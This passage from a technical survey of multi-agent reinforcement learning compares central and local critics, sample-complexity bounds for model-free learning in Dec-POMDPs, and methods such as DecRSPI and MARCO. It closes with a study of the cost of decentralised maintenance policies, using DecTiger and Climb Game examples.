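where the sum covers the agent's possible actions aᵢ′, and a₋ᵢ stands for the other agents' actions. Suppose a DecTiger agent chooses at random at the last step, the tiger is on the left and its partner opens the right-hand door. The team gets 20 if the agent opens the same door, 9 if it listens and −100 if it opens the left-hand door. The average is −23.7, so opening the right-hand door gets a credit of 43.7.

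Amato reports that MAPPO, which also has a central critic, and IPPO both perform very well on standard benchmarks, while researchers have largely moved on from MADDPG and COMA.

### Why a central critic may not improve coordination

Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024) prove in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that if the critics are accurate, a central critic based on all the agents' histories gives the same expected policy gradient as separate critics based on local histories. They question the claims, made in many papers, that central critics help agents cooperate and make learning more stable.

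The proof rests on a simple relation between the two kinds of value:

Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) = E[ Q(h, a) | hᵢ, aᵢ ].

While it learns its values, a local critic averages over what the other agents might have seen and done. A central critic keeps these cases separate, but the agent's policy can't respond to them, so the policy update averages over them anyway.

Lyu and colleagues illustrate the consequence with the Climb Game, in which two agents each make one choice:

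| | Agent 1 chooses a | Agent 1 chooses b | Agent 1 chooses c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 2 chooses a | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 2 chooses b | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Agent 2 chooses c | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The agents earn the most, 11, when both choose a. But if both start by choosing at random, agent 1 can expect −6.3 from a, −7.7 from b and 3.7 from c, and agent 2 also does best with c, so both shift towards c. In 50 runs with each kind of critic, the agents settled on c and earned 5, although agent 2 could then have raised this to 6 by switching to b. The central critic can represent the payoff of 11, but it can't make either agent choose a while the other rarely does. VDN has the same weakness here, because after random play its individual functions would rank the actions by the same averages.

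A central critic can also make the policy updates noisier. Suppose a DecTiger agent has heard the tiger on the left, has one step left and opens the right-hand door, while its partner opens the door opposite its own sound. The critics would supply these values:

| Information the critic uses | Possible values | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own history | −12.2 | −12.2 | 0 |
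| Both agents' histories | 17.9 or −100 | −12.2 | 51 |
| Both histories and the state | 20, −50 or −100 | −12.2 | 52 |

All three have the same average, but the values vary more with more information. Lyu and colleagues prove that this ordering holds in general for the variance of the gradient. More detailed values are a disadvantage here because the agent can't tell which case it is in.

### Critics that use only the state

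COMA and MADDPG popularised critics that use the state instead of the agents' histories, which is attractive because the state is usually much simpler. But Lyu and colleagues prove that such a critic can be biased, so that the average policy update is wrong however many samples the agents collect.

Two histories that lead to the same belief about the state can lead to different future actions, and therefore different expected rewards. But a critic that uses only the state must give both histories the same average value. Defining its values also takes care, because how likely the agents are to take a given action in a given state can change over time.

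Their main example is a version of DecTiger in which opening a door ends the episode. Both agents listen twice and then open the door that seems safer, choosing at random if their sounds disagree. A state-only critic values listening together at −18.2, wherever the tiger is and whatever the agents have heard. The true value is −16.2 at the start. If both agents have heard the tiger on the left twice, listening once more and then opening the right-hand door is worth about 17.9. (The paper gives 19.93, which leaves out the 2 points that listening costs.)

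The state-only critic cannot represent this increase, so it gives the agents no credit for gathering information. Amato expects agents trained this way to open a door without listening first.

A critic that uses both the state and all the histories avoids this bias because its values, averaged over the possible states, equal those of a critic based on the histories alone. Its updates vary the most, but Lyu and colleagues recommend it as the default because it is often easier to learn in practice.

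### What happened in the experiments

On most benchmarks, Lyu and colleagues found little difference between local critics and central critics based on histories, but where they did differ, the central critic usually did worse. In DecTiger, agents with local critics learned to cooperate adequately, while those with a central critic learned to open an agreed door at the first step without listening, which gives an average reward of −15. In a task where agents had to catch a moving target together, the central critic fell further behind when the researchers enlarged the grid from 6 × 6 to 12 × 12.

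State-only critics did better than the theory might suggest, with the best overall results in most scenarios of the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a popular combat benchmark. Agents there can see most of what matters nearby, so remembering earlier observations adds little and the bias is small.

In another task, two agents had to push a box to a nearby target worth 10 or a distant one worth 100. Agents trained with a history-based critic settled for the nearby target, while those trained with a state-only critic reached the distant one. Lyu and colleagues suggest that the state-only critic's bias happened to push the agents out of a poor local optimum, an effect that can't be relied on elsewhere. State-only critics did not help in a recycling task where agents had to cooperate to collect large items.

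Critics that used both the state and the histories performed about as well as the others on most tasks and usually better on complicated ones. In a predator-prey task, they clearly outperformed the others late in training.

### Replies to the criticism

The strongest reply is that real critics are never perfectly accurate. Local critics have the best theoretical properties, but they are hard to learn because their values keep changing as the other agents change their policies. *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a trade-off in which central critics have less bias in practice but more variance, and neither kind is likely to perform better every time. The equal-gradient proof therefore rules out a general advantage for accurate central critics, but they may still learn faster.

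*A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) supports training with extra information more directly, showing that it can remove errors that arise when an agent with limited memory treats different situations as the same.

Another reply is to change the critic's inputs. *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion* (Louette, Sánchez Roncero and colleagues, 2026) gives the critic the true state and the policy's own memory, a compressed version of its history. In simulations of one quadrotor chasing another, this critic learned faster and led to better results than one that used the full history and the state. It had only a slight advantage over a state-only critic in an arena with walls, where the history contains useful information that the state lacks. Only the pursuer was learning, so the experiment tests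 the value of extra information during training but not coordination within a team.

These disagreements help explain why no single CTDE method is clearly ahead. At the end of 2024, Amato considered QPLEX one of the best performers and listed both it and MAPPO among the methods that had largely replaced earlier ones. MAPPO remains a standard choice in comparisons from 2026, but the TABX results showed that it doesn't consistently beat IPPO. Amato also reports that MAPPO did best when researchers hand-picked the information its critic received, because the critic then didn't have to learn which details to ignore.

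## How much experience it takes to replace a model

For very small problems, estimates of how much experience a team needs in place of a model range from 10,000 samples to more than 10^15 episodes. Much of the difference comes from what the learner can see during training and whether the figure is a measurement or a worst-case guarantee.

### Counting what a learner must estimate

A trainer who can see the tiger and both agents' actions could estimate DecTiger's model directly. Two states and nine joint actions make 18 combinations, each with one free transition probability and one reward. Each combination of joint action and next state also has four possible joint observations, whose probabilities add up to 1, so three are free. The model therefore has 18 transition probabilities, 54 observation probabilities and 18 rewards, or 90 numbers, plus one for the tiger's starting position. This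 total is the same at any horizon.

An agent that learns from its local history has to cover |A|^T · |O|^(T−1) pairs of a full-length history and an action. The table compares the two counts for DecTiger and for the box-pushing benchmark, which has 100 states:

| Benchmark | Numbers in the model | Pairs at horizon 3 | Pairs at horizon 4 | Pairs at horizon 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DecTiger | about 90 | 108 | 648 | 3,888 |
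| Box pushing | about 198,000 | 1,600 | 32,000 | 640,000 |

DecTiger's model is small because the problem has only two states. In box pushing, the model is larger than the set of pairs to learn until horizon 5. Models also grow with the number of agents. With ten agents in DecTiger, an unstructured observation function would have about 121 million free probabilities, while each agent would still have 108 pairs to learn at horizon 3. A trainer who knew that the agents hear independently could specify the observation function with far fewer probabilities.

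The smaller count is also of little use to an agent that hears only its own sounds. Suppose both DecTiger agents listen at the first step, and at the second step one of them opens a door in half of all episodes. The other agent's two sounds then agree 62% of the time. It would hear the same thing if its partner always listened and the sounds were 75% accurate, so it can't tell the effect of the model from the effect of its partner's policy. In DecTiger the agent could tell from the team's reward that a door had opened, but rewards in other problems may be less informative.

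### From errors in the model to lost reward

An estimated model is useful only if its errors don't make the resulting plan much worse. Suppose every estimated reward is within ε_R of the true one. Suppose also that, for every state and joint action, the absolute differences between the estimated and true probabilities of each next state and joint observation sum to at most ε_P. Let Δ be the gap between the largest and smallest rewards, which is 121 in DecTiger.

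Now fix a joint policy and let D_k be the largest possible error in its value with k steps left. At most half of ε_P is probability in the wrong place, and misplacing an outcome changes the later rewards by at most (k − 1)Δ. Therefore

D_k ≤ ε_R + ½ · ε_P · (k − 1) · Δ + D_(k−1), with D_0 = 0.

Adding this up over all the steps gives

D_T ≤ T · ε_R + ε_P · Δ · T(T − 1)/4.

The planner may overrate the policy it chooses and underrate the best one, each by up to D_T, so the chosen policy is worth at most 2·D_T less than the best one. The loss from wrong probabilities can grow with the square of the horizon, but not exponentially. An error in the initial state distribution would add another term to the bound.

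In *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing*, Liu and Zhang (2023) prove a bound of the same form for agents that share some of their information. *Learning in POMDPs is Sample-Efficient with Hindsight Observability* (2023) contains a similar single-agent lemma that also covers errors in the transition and observation functions.

The bound does not depend on the policy, so one set of data is enough to evaluate all 4.8 million joint policies for DecTiger at horizon 3. In contrast, the averages that an independent learner collects go out of date when its partner changes policy.

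To turn the bound into a number of episodes, we need to know how quickly ε_P shrinks. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Centralized Model and Exploration Policy for Multi-Agent RL*, use a standard inequality for this. After m tries of one state and joint action with k possible outcomes, the error is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

√( (2/m) · ln((2^k − 2)/δ) ).

In DecTiger k is 8, for two tiger positions and four joint observations. The next table shows what it takes to guarantee a loss of at most one point with 95% confidence, if the trainer sees the states and already knows the rewards and the starting distribution:

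| Horizon | Tries of each state and joint action | Minimum episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.0 million | 18 million |
| 4 | 12 million | 54 million |
| 5 | 33 million | 120 million |
| 10 | 680 million | 1.2 billion |

These numbers grow roughly with the cube of the horizon. For MCQ-alt, whose agents take turns learning from local histories, the formula gives at least 5 × 10^15 episodes per turn at horizon 5. This guarantees only an accurate value for one agent's best response. The trainer with a model can find a nearly optimal joint policy if it can also solve the planning problem, which is no easier than before.

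Both guarantees are very cautious. If the trainer estimates that listening is 80% accurate when it is actually 85%, the bound allows a loss of about 60 points at horizon 3, but a planner with this estimate still chooses the usual tree and loses nothing. With an estimate of 70%, the planner would make both agents listen at every step, which loses 11.2 points. A thousand observed sounds are usually enough to avoid an error that large.

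### Planning from a simulator

A program can also use samples to plan without first estimating a model. Wu, Zilberstein and Chen (2012) describe one such method, DecRSPI, in *Rollout Sampling Policy Iteration for Decentralized POMDPs*, having first presented it in 2010. DecRSPI plans centrally, before the mission. It needs a resettable simulator that reveals the state, the reward and every agent's observations, but it doesn't need the model's probabilities.

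DecRSPI gives each agent a small finite-state controller with a separate layer of nodes for each time step and one action per node. The program then works as follows:

1. It runs simple guiding policies in the simulator and counts how often each state occurs at each step. This gives it a set of typical beliefs.
2. It starts at the last step and works backwards. For each belief, it picks one agent and holds the others' policies fixed.
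3. For each action of that agent, it estimates from simulated runs how good each next node would be after each observation. A linear program then finds the best probabilities for moving between nodes.
4. It keeps the action that does best in further simulated runs, and moves on to the next agent until none can improve.

With three nodes per layer and 20 samples per estimate, DecRSPI's results were close to those of PBIP-IPG, a leading planner of the time that used the full model, on two benchmarks, meeting on a grid and the Mars rovers. On box pushing, DecRSPI needed about 40 samples per estimate to come as close. On all three benchmarks, its results were far better than those of agents that each followed a policy gradient independently. For the Mars rovers at horizon 20, DecRSPI took 50 seconds, while PBIP-IPG could take more than four hours.

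The method also works with larger teams. Wu and colleagues ran it on networks of up to 20 sensors tracking two targets, and the 20-sensor network has about 3.5 billion joint actions. The computation grows only linearly with the number of agents, excluding the simulator's running time.

Using 20 samples per estimate adds up to much more than 20 episodes, because a single pass through both agents' policies in box pushing at horizon 20 involves almost 7,000 estimates. The beliefs also came partly from policies that the researchers had computed from the model for the fully observable problem, so this test still relied on the model. The larger sensor network test is better evidence because it used only random guiding policies.

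Samples this small offer no useful guarantee. To estimate the value of a policy with an error below ε and a probability of failure δ, Hoeffding's inequality requires

K = (range of total reward)² · ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

simulated runs. For DecTiger at horizon 3, an error of one point and 95% confidence, K is about 197,000. Twenty runs would guarantee an error of no more than 99 points. There is no meaningful bound for the method as a whole either, because the guiding policies may miss important situations, the agents may settle on a local optimum, and errors may build up from one step to the next. DecRSPI shows that a simulator can often replace written-out probabilities at little cost, but it still depends on a central program that sees everything.

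### Learning a model and exploring with it

A simulator may be slow, or the agents may have only the real environment to practise in. MARCO, a method by Zhang and colleagues, is designed to use as few real samples as possible by building a simulator. During training, neural networks learn to predict the next state, the reward, all the agents' observations and whether the episode ends. The agents then practise in this learned model, where episodes use no real samples.

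The networks take the state and the joint action as input, so the model stays correct whatever the agents' policies are. If each agent instead learned to predict its own next observation from its last one, its predictions would go out of date whenever a partner changed its policy, just as an independent learner's values do.

MARCO trains several copies of the model and picks one at random for each practice run, so that the agents don't learn to exploit the errors of a single copy. It also uses the copies to decide where to collect more data. Inside the model, it trains a separate exploration policy, which has access to the state, to maximise the predicted reward plus a bonus where the copies' predictions differ. MARCO then uses this policy to collect real samples.

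Zhang and colleagues compared MARCO with the most efficient of three model-free methods on each of three tasks. In the switch riddle, three agents visit a room one at a time and can communicate only through a light switch. One of them must announce when all have been there. In a harder version, the agents first have to cross a bridge. In the reference game, two agents must each reach a landmark that only the other can identify. The table shows how many real samples each method needed to learn the task, based on eight runs:

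| Task | Model-free method | Its samples | MARCO's samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch riddle | Independent Q-learning | 200,000 | 10,000 |
| Reference game | QMIX | about 1 million | 50,000 |
| Switch riddle with bridge | VDN | about 600,000 | 50,000 |

MARCO did not learn the bridge task without the exploration policy, and without the bonus for disagreement it learned a worse policy. Each agent can move left, move right or end the episode, so if all three act at random, the probability that at least one of them ends the episode at any given step is 0.70. (The paper gives 0.3, which is the probability that nobody does.) The chance that random actions take all three straight across is 1 in 19,683.

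The 12- to 20-fold reduction is large, but it may not all be due to the model. Independent Q-learners have no access to the state, while MARCO uses it for both prediction and exploration. The tasks are also short, with at most nine steps in the two switch riddles.

The same paper proves that a simplified version of the method, adapted from an algorithm called R-MAX, acts nearly optimally in all but a polynomial number of episodes. The number depends on the sizes of the state space and the joint action space. The proof assumes:

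- a finite number of states, actions and observations;
- a finite horizon and rewards between 0 and 1;
- a trainer who sees the states and joint actions;
- observations that follow from the state with certainty.

DecTiger's noisy sounds violate the last condition, although we could satisfy it by treating the sounds as part of the state the trainer sees. The larger limitation is computational, because the algorithm evaluates every joint policy in its estimated model, which would mean 3.8 × 10^29 policies for DecTiger at horizon 5.

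Other work has tried to avoid using the state. MAMBPO, developed at the same time as MARCO, predicts the next joint observation from the current one. Zhang and colleagues point out that this can fail when the past matters. If a light comes on ten steps after someone presses the switch, the agents' current observations don't show when it will come on. *Bayesian Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Latent World Models* also doesn't use the state. The theory of learning in POMDPs suggests when methods can work without the state.

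### When learning takes exponentially many episodes

A combination lock illustrates the worst case. An agent enters 20 binary digits, observing nothing along the way, and gets a reward at the end if all are right. The model has only about two states per step, "all correct so far" and "already wrong", but the agent may have to try all 1,048,576 combinations. If it could see the state, it would know at once when a digit was wrong and would need at most 21 episodes.

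Finding a nearly optimal policy for a POMDP can take a number of samples exponential in the length of the episode. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Partially Observable Markov Games* (Liu, Szepesvári and Jin, 2022) credits the proof to Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford (2016). A POMDP is a Dec-POMDP with one agent, so the result also applies to Dec-POMDPs.

The lock also shows how much worse off a local learner can be than a centralised trainer. If the agent has a partner who can see whether the digits so far are correct but whose actions have no effect, the two agents' observations together reveal the state. A trainer who sees both agents' observations can then find the combination quickly, but agents that learn only from their local histories and the final reward are no better off than before.

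Liu, Szepesvári and Jin prove a related result for games between two opponents. In their example, the learner makes a sequence of binary choices, and most sequences give the opponent information it can use to win. Only the opponent sees which sequences do this, so the learner may need exponentially many episodes to find a safe one. This holds even if the opponent follows a fixed policy known to the learner and the joint observations reveal the state exactly. If the players can see each other's observations and actions after every episode, the learner needs only polynomially many episodes to approach the reward it could guarantee against any opponent.

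The replay adds nothing to what the learner sees while it acts, so the improvement comes entirely from extra information during training. Rehearsal works on the same principle. *Learning in POMDPs is Sample-Efficient with Hindsight Observability* applies it to a single agent that finds out the hidden states only afterwards.

### Observations that reveal enough

A learner that never sees the state can still avoid the exponential worst case if its observations are informative. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) proves that a polynomial number of samples is enough if the POMDP meets a condition of this kind, called weakly revealing. In the simplest version of this condition, different beliefs about the state always lead to different distributions of observations. A number α measures how far the POMDP is from violating the condition.

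Liu, Szepesvári and Jin extend the result to several agents. Only the joint observations have to be revealing, so no single agent needs to see much. The trainer controls all the agents and sees all their observations. It keeps every model that explains the data almost as well as the best one, evaluates joint policies under the most favourable of these models, and tries out an equilibrium. The number of episodes needed is polynomial in 1/α, the horizon and the numbers of states, joint actions and joint observations.

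An equilibrium may be a poor local optimum for a team. But a team's best joint policy is also an equilibrium, so a program that always chose the most promising equilibrium could probably reach the optimum with a similar number of samples. The paper doesn't state this. The computation is intractable in general, and the number of joint actions and observations still grows exponentially with the number of agents.

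A stricter condition, called γ-observability, makes the computation easier too. For any two beliefs b and b′, the resulting distributions of joint observations must differ by at least γ times as much as the beliefs do:

‖Oᵀb − Oᵀb′‖₁ ≥ γ · ‖b − b′‖₁,

where O is the table of observation probabilities for each state. *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (2022) uses this condition to learn single-agent policies in quasi-polynomial time. Quasi-polynomial means that the exponent grows with the logarithm of the problem's size, which is slower than exponential growth. The method works because informative observations soon make up for anything the agent has forgotten, so it only needs to remember the recent past.

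When both DecTiger agents listen, γ is 0.7. But the weakly revealing condition must hold at every step, and after a door opens the sounds give no information about where the tiger is, so γ is zero. DecTiger does satisfy a looser version of the condition, which applies to two steps together, because the agents can listen again after opening a door.

### Teams that share information while they act

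Liu and Zhang show that γ-observability is not enough for a team. Even finding an approximate equilibrium is PSPACE-hard if the agents have informative joint observations but no suitable way to share information, and equally so if they share information but their observations aren't informative. With both, they obtain an algorithm whose running time and number of samples are at most

(AO)^( C · γ⁻⁴ · log(SHO/(γε)) ) · log(1/δ),

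where A and O are the numbers of joint actions and joint observations, S is the number of states, H is the horizon and C is an unspecified constant. The result covers several standard forms of sharing, such as telling everyone what happened one step late. In all of them, what the agents infer from the shared information must not depend on which policies they followed earlier. The algorithm plans with the common-information coordinator, but keeps only the recent part of the shared memory.

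The formula describes how the requirement grows but does not give a practical estimate. For a problem the size of DecTiger at horizon 3, with γ = 0.7, an error equivalent to one point and C set to 1, it comes to about 10^54.

These guarantees are for an equilibrium. To find the team optimum, the coordinator must choose the best set of prescriptions at each step, which is NP-hard even for two agents. Liu and Zhang identify three structures that make this choice tractable:

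- only one agent at a time affects the state, and the reward is a sum of separate terms for each agent;
- the agents' private information is nested, so that each agent knows everything the agents below it know;
- the state, observations and rewards split into a separate part for each agent.

DecTiger with sounds shared one step late has none of these.

*Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures* (Liu, You and Zhang, March 2026) extends these results to agents that also learn what to share. Its results require a quasi-classical information structure, in which any agent whose situation depends on another's action also knows what the other agent knew when it acted. Ordinary DecTiger is not quasi-classical, because if one agent opens a door, the sounds its partner hears later depend on that choice, but the partner doesn't know what the first agent had heard.

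For several quasi-classical forms of sharing, their algorithm learns a nearly optimal joint policy with a quasi-polynomial number of samples. The theorem makes these further assumptions:

- The joint observations satisfy γ-observability.
- Agents decide what to share using only information that everyone already has.
- Agents never share or use past actions that had no effect on the state.
- If we leave out any one agent, the others' observations still distinguish all beliefs about the state.
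- The team can solve the choice of prescriptions at each step in polynomial time.

Liu, You and Zhang show that the problem becomes NP-hard or PSPACE-hard if they drop any one of the first four assumptions or the quasi-classical structure. They also show that the last assumption does not hold in general. Some forms of sharing satisfy it only with additional structure like that in the earlier paper.

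The experiments used DecTiger and a 3 × 3 grid, with 20 random seeds. Even the setting labelled "No Sharing" let the agents exchange information one step late, so the experiments don't cover an ordinary Dec-POMDP. On the grid at horizon 10, agents that shared everything immediately learned policies worth 0.15, compared with 0.73 for agents that shared with a delay. More information can't lower the best achievable reward, so the agents with full sharing must have been far from learning their best policy. The guarantee holds with enough samples, but a practical run may not have enough.

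### What would settle the question

Learning without a model can take a moderate or a prohibitive amount of experience, depending first on who does the learning. A central trainer that sees the states, or informative enough joint observations, needs a number of samples that grows only polynomially with the horizon. Agents that learn from local histories can need exponentially many episodes, but the lock example gives the learner no useful observations.

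The open case is problems like DecTiger, where each agent's own observations are informative but its partner's history stays hidden. None of these papers proves a lower bound on the number of episodes such agents need. The known upper bounds grow exponentially with the horizon, but the problem itself may not require that growth. A lower bound that grew at the same rate would show that it does, while an algorithm that needed only polynomially many episodes would rule it out.

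Experiments could help in the meantime if they varied only what the learner knows. Neither the MARCO comparison nor the rehearsal experiments did so. A cleaner test would run one algorithm, with the same exploration rule and form of policy, in four conditions: with local histories and rewards only, with all the agents' observations and actions revealed after each episode, with the hidden states revealed too, and with the full model. DecTiger would suit this test because its optimal values are known up to horizon 15. If the ratio of episodes needed in the first condition to those needed in the second multiplied with each step added to the horizon, restricting agents to local information would soon become impractical. If the ratio stayed constant, many teams could run the extra episodes.

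## How much reward is lost when agents train and act on local information

With enough experience, a team may learn the best policy it can carry out, but that policy can still earn less than the agents would earn by pooling their observations. The gap between the pooled-information bound and a learned policy therefore has two parts:

bound − learned value = (bound − best decentralised value) + (best decentralised value − learned value).

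The difference in the first bracket is the information loss. It remains even if the agents learn perfectly, and only communication can reduce it. The difference in the second bracket is the learning loss, which includes failures to coordinate, and a better algorithm can reduce it. Three earlier examples show how differently the two can combine:

| Problem and learner | Bound | Best decentralised value | Learned value | Information loss | Learning loss |
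|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DecTiger, horizon 5, oSARSA | 26.8 | 7.03 | 6.99 | 19.8 | 0.04 |
| DecTiger, horizon 6, oSARSA | 35.1 | 10.38 | 2.34 | 24.7 | 8.0 |
| Climb Game, agents with critics | 11 | 11 | 5 | 0 | 6 |

oSARSA's policy at horizon 5 (top row) is almost the best that agents without communication can follow, while the Climb Game agents (bottom row) could have more than doubled their reward. But measured against the bound, oSARSA loses 74% and the Climb Game agents lose 55%, so a reader who knew only the bound and the learned value would probably think the Climb Game agents had learned better.

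### Maintaining a system with spare parts

Prateek Bhustali and three colleagues measured the combined gap in *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*. They define the price of decentralisation as

(C_dec − C*) / C*,

where C_dec is the expected cost of a decentralised policy and C* is the expected cost of the best central policy.

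The test problem is a system with four components and one agent to maintain each. A component can be undamaged, badly damaged or failed, and at every step its agent can do nothing, inspect it or repair it. The system works as long as at least k components work, so all four must work when k = 4, and one is enough when k = 1.

Repairs cost between 30 and 90. Inspections, which are imperfect, cost between 3 and 8. A fixed charge of 4 for starting work gives the agents a reason to coordinate their timing. The team also pays 750 times the probability that the system is down. Each step's costs count for 20% less than those of the step before.

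SARSOP, a POMDP planner that knows the full model and uses the beliefs about all four components, provides the central reference. The researchers compared it with nine learning algorithms, training each ten times. Two, DDQN and the joint actor-critic, use a single controller that chooses among all 81 joint actions. DCMAC also uses every belief but chooses each agent's action separately. In the other six, each agent acts only on its belief about its own component. Among these six, IACC has a central critic and IAC has local ones.

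The table shows the percentage by which each algorithm's cost exceeded SARSOP's. The figures are for the best of the ten runs, except in the last column, which gives the median run.

| Algorithm | Training | Acts on | 4 needed | 3 needed | 2 needed | 1 needed | 1 needed, median run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDQN | Central | All beliefs | 0.4 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Joint actor-critic | Central | All beliefs | 0.3 | 2.6 | 3.7 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
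| DCMAC | Central | All beliefs | 0.3 | 2.4 | 4.2 | 6.8 | 7.0 |
| IACC | Central | Own belief | 0.2 | 2.2 | 5.6 | 6.3 | 10.1 |
| MAPPO | Central | Own belief | 0.1 | 2.1 | 6.8 | 7.4 | 12.6 |
| QMIX | Central | Own belief | 0.0 | 1.7 | 4.1 | 12.5 | 19.6 |
| VDN | Central | Own belief | −0.1 | 1.8 | 7.5 | 15.4 | 20.4 |
| IPPO | Local | Own belief | 0.2 | 2.2 | 5.3 | 8.6 | 10.9 |
| IAC | Local | Own belief | 1.2 | 2.8 | 5.8 | 14.9 | 30.8 |

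Bhustali and colleagues report that the average loss of reward rises from 0.3% when the system needs all four components to 10.3% when it needs only one. These averages include DCMAC, although its agents see everything. Excluding DCMAC raises the 10.3% to 10.9%. Typical runs did worse than the best ones, and two of the ten IAC runs ended with policies that cost more than four times as much as SARSOP's.

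How the agents trained mattered less than the redundancy did. When only one component was needed, MAPPO's best run beat IPPO's, but IPPO's median run beat MAPPO's. The central critic made a larger difference between IACC and IAC. Comparing one pair with the other is less fair, because MAPPO and IPPO trained for 20 million steps and the other algorithms for 2.5 million. Even the locally trained agents shared one network, so none of the nine algorithms was fully decentralised.

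The trend also appeared in systems with two or three components, without the fixed charge for starting work, and with half the failure penalty. QMIX, MAPPO and IPPO showed the same pattern when run from a separate software library with its default settings. But the researchers had tuned all nine algorithms on the system that needs three components, so poor tuning may explain some of the loss on other systems.

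Rules of thumb did much worse. These rules set how often to inspect, how many components to inspect and how much damage triggers a repair. The best settings found cost 22%, 18%, 15% and 39% more than SARSOP as the number of components needed fell from four to one. Many earlier studies compared their methods only with heuristics of this kind. For the most redundant system, that comparison would make IACC's best policy look like a clear success, because it costs 24% less than the best heuristic, but would not show that it costs 6.3% more than SARSOP.

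### How much of this loss is due to learning

SARSOP's policy uses all four beliefs, so its cost estimates the pooled-information bound. The price of decentralisation therefore includes both the information loss and the learning loss. Bhustali and colleagues acknowledge both losses but don't separate them, though their results set some limits on each.

DCMAC's agents have no information loss because they see every belief, so each could carry out its part of the best central policy exactly. The whole 6.8% is therefore learning loss. IACC's agents had far less information and still did slightly better.

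For agents that see only their own component, the best policy found by any algorithm limits the information loss, because the best decentralised policy can't cost more than that one. Whatever another algorithm loses beyond this limit must be learning loss. The next table applies this to the six algorithms that act on local beliefs, using unrounded figures:

| Components needed | Average loss | Largest possible information loss | Smallest possible average learning loss |
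|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.3% | about 0 | 0.3% |
| 3 | 2.1% | 1.7% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 5.9% | 4.1% | 1.7% |
| 1 | 10.9% | 6.3% | 4.6% |

Redundancy therefore makes learning harder, but it is unclear whether most of the 10.9% comes from learning or from the lack of shared information.

The reference is also uncertain, because SARSOP stopped after 48 hours without proving its policies optimal. With one component needed, its policy costs 50.41, but its lower bound on the optimal cost is only 43.67. If the optimum were that low, IACC's policy would cost 23% more than the optimum instead of 6%, and the information loss could be correspondingly larger. This uncertainty doesn't affect the differences between the local algorithms, such as VDN's best policy costing 4.60 more than IACC's.

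In IACC's best policy for that system, the agents coordinate without communicating. Agents 3 and 4, whose repairs cost the most, let their components fail. Agents 1 and 2 each repair every five steps, with agent 2 starting at step 4 and agent 1 at step 7. They don't observe the time, but because they never inspect, their beliefs change in a fixed way between repairs, which lets them time their repairs.

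Sharing beliefs would not improve this policy, since neither agent learns anything the other couldn't predict. SARSOP's policy also maintains components 1 and 2, but it uses inspections to decide when to repair. It is unclear how much of that advantage two agents could keep if each saw only its own inspection results.

### Why spare parts make coordination matter

A smaller example shows how redundancy can cause an information loss. Suppose a system has two components, each of which has independently failed with probability one half. Each agent sees only its own component. Repairing component 1 costs 10, repairing component 2 costs 20, and a system failure costs 100.

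If the system needs both components, each agent should repair its own component whenever it has failed. This costs 15 on average, and sharing observations would not reduce it. If the system needs only one component, agents that share their observations repair component 1 only when both have failed, at an average cost of 2.5. Without sharing, the best plan is for agent 1 to repair its component whenever it has failed and for agent 2 never to repair, which costs 5 on average, so the information loss is 2.5. If both agents instead repair every failure they see, the average cost is 15, which adds a learning loss of 10.

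Bhustali and colleagues use a one-step game to isolate the learning problem. Both components have failed and the agents only have to decide who repairs, so there is no information loss. With the same costs as above, the rewards are:

| Who repairs | Both components needed | One is enough | VDN's fit when one is enough | Closest monotonic fit when one is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −100 | −100 | −75 | −100 |
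| Agent 1 only | −110 | −10 | −35 | −20 |
| Agent 2 only | −120 | −20 | −45 | −20 |
| Both | −30 | −30 | −5 | −20 |

When one component is enough, the agents should repair only component 1. If all four outcomes count equally, the best fit for VDN's sum of individual values makes repairing better than doing nothing by

c_f/2 − cᵢ,

where c_f is the failure penalty and cᵢ is agent i's repair cost. This is 40 for agent 1 and 30 for agent 2. The formula is the same for both systems, so VDN makes both agents repair in either case. That is optimal when the system needs both components, but otherwise it wastes 20.

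QMIX's monotonic function is more flexible, but each agent must still rank its actions in the same order whatever its partner does. Here agent 1 should repair if agent 2 doesn't, and do nothing if agent 2 does. A monotonic function can still rank "agent 1 only" highest if agent 2 ranks doing nothing above repairing, so the paper goes too far in concluding that QMIX cannot represent the optimal joint action. But the function can't fit the whole table. With equal weights, the closest fit gives −20 to every outcome in which somebody repairs, so the agents don't learn that one repair is better than two.

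Agents that follow a policy gradient can do better in this game. Agent 1 gains from repairing while agent 2 repairs less than 90% of the time, and agent 2 gains while agent 1 repairs less than 80% of the time. If both start at random, both repair more often at first. Agent 1 has more to gain and passes 80% while agent 2 is still below 90%. Agent 2 then stops repairing, and the team reaches the optimum. This fits the smaller losses of IACC, MAPPO and IPPO in the most redundant system, but not the large loss of IAC.

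### Three ways that learning goes wrong

The same game can illustrate non-stationarity, the problem that each agent's environment changes as its partner learns. Suppose both agents have learned to repair, for a reward of −30. Agent 1 could raise this to −20 by stopping, and agent 2 could raise it to −10 the same way. If both stop at once, they get −100, so both have reason to start repairing again. In the four-component system, each agent has more partners to adapt to and may see the effects of their changes only many steps later.

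Credit assignment is the problem of working out which agents contributed to a shared reward. Suppose agent 2 makes a well-timed repair in the same step that agent 4 wastes 90 on a needless one. The team's cost rises, and a learner that receives only the total may count this against both repairs. It would need many other episodes, in which agent 4 behaves differently, to learn that agent 2's repair was worthwhile.

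Agents can also settle for safe actions and miss better joint ones, as in the Climb Game, where the agents earn 11 if both choose a but get −30 if one chooses a and the other b. Bhustali and colleagues had agents play this game 25 times in a row, so the best possible total was 275, and trained each algorithm 30 times. Both single controllers reached 275. DCMAC always settled on the safer pair of actions worth 7, for a total of 175, and IACC usually did the same. VDN reached at most 150, and QMIX found the optimum in only a few runs.

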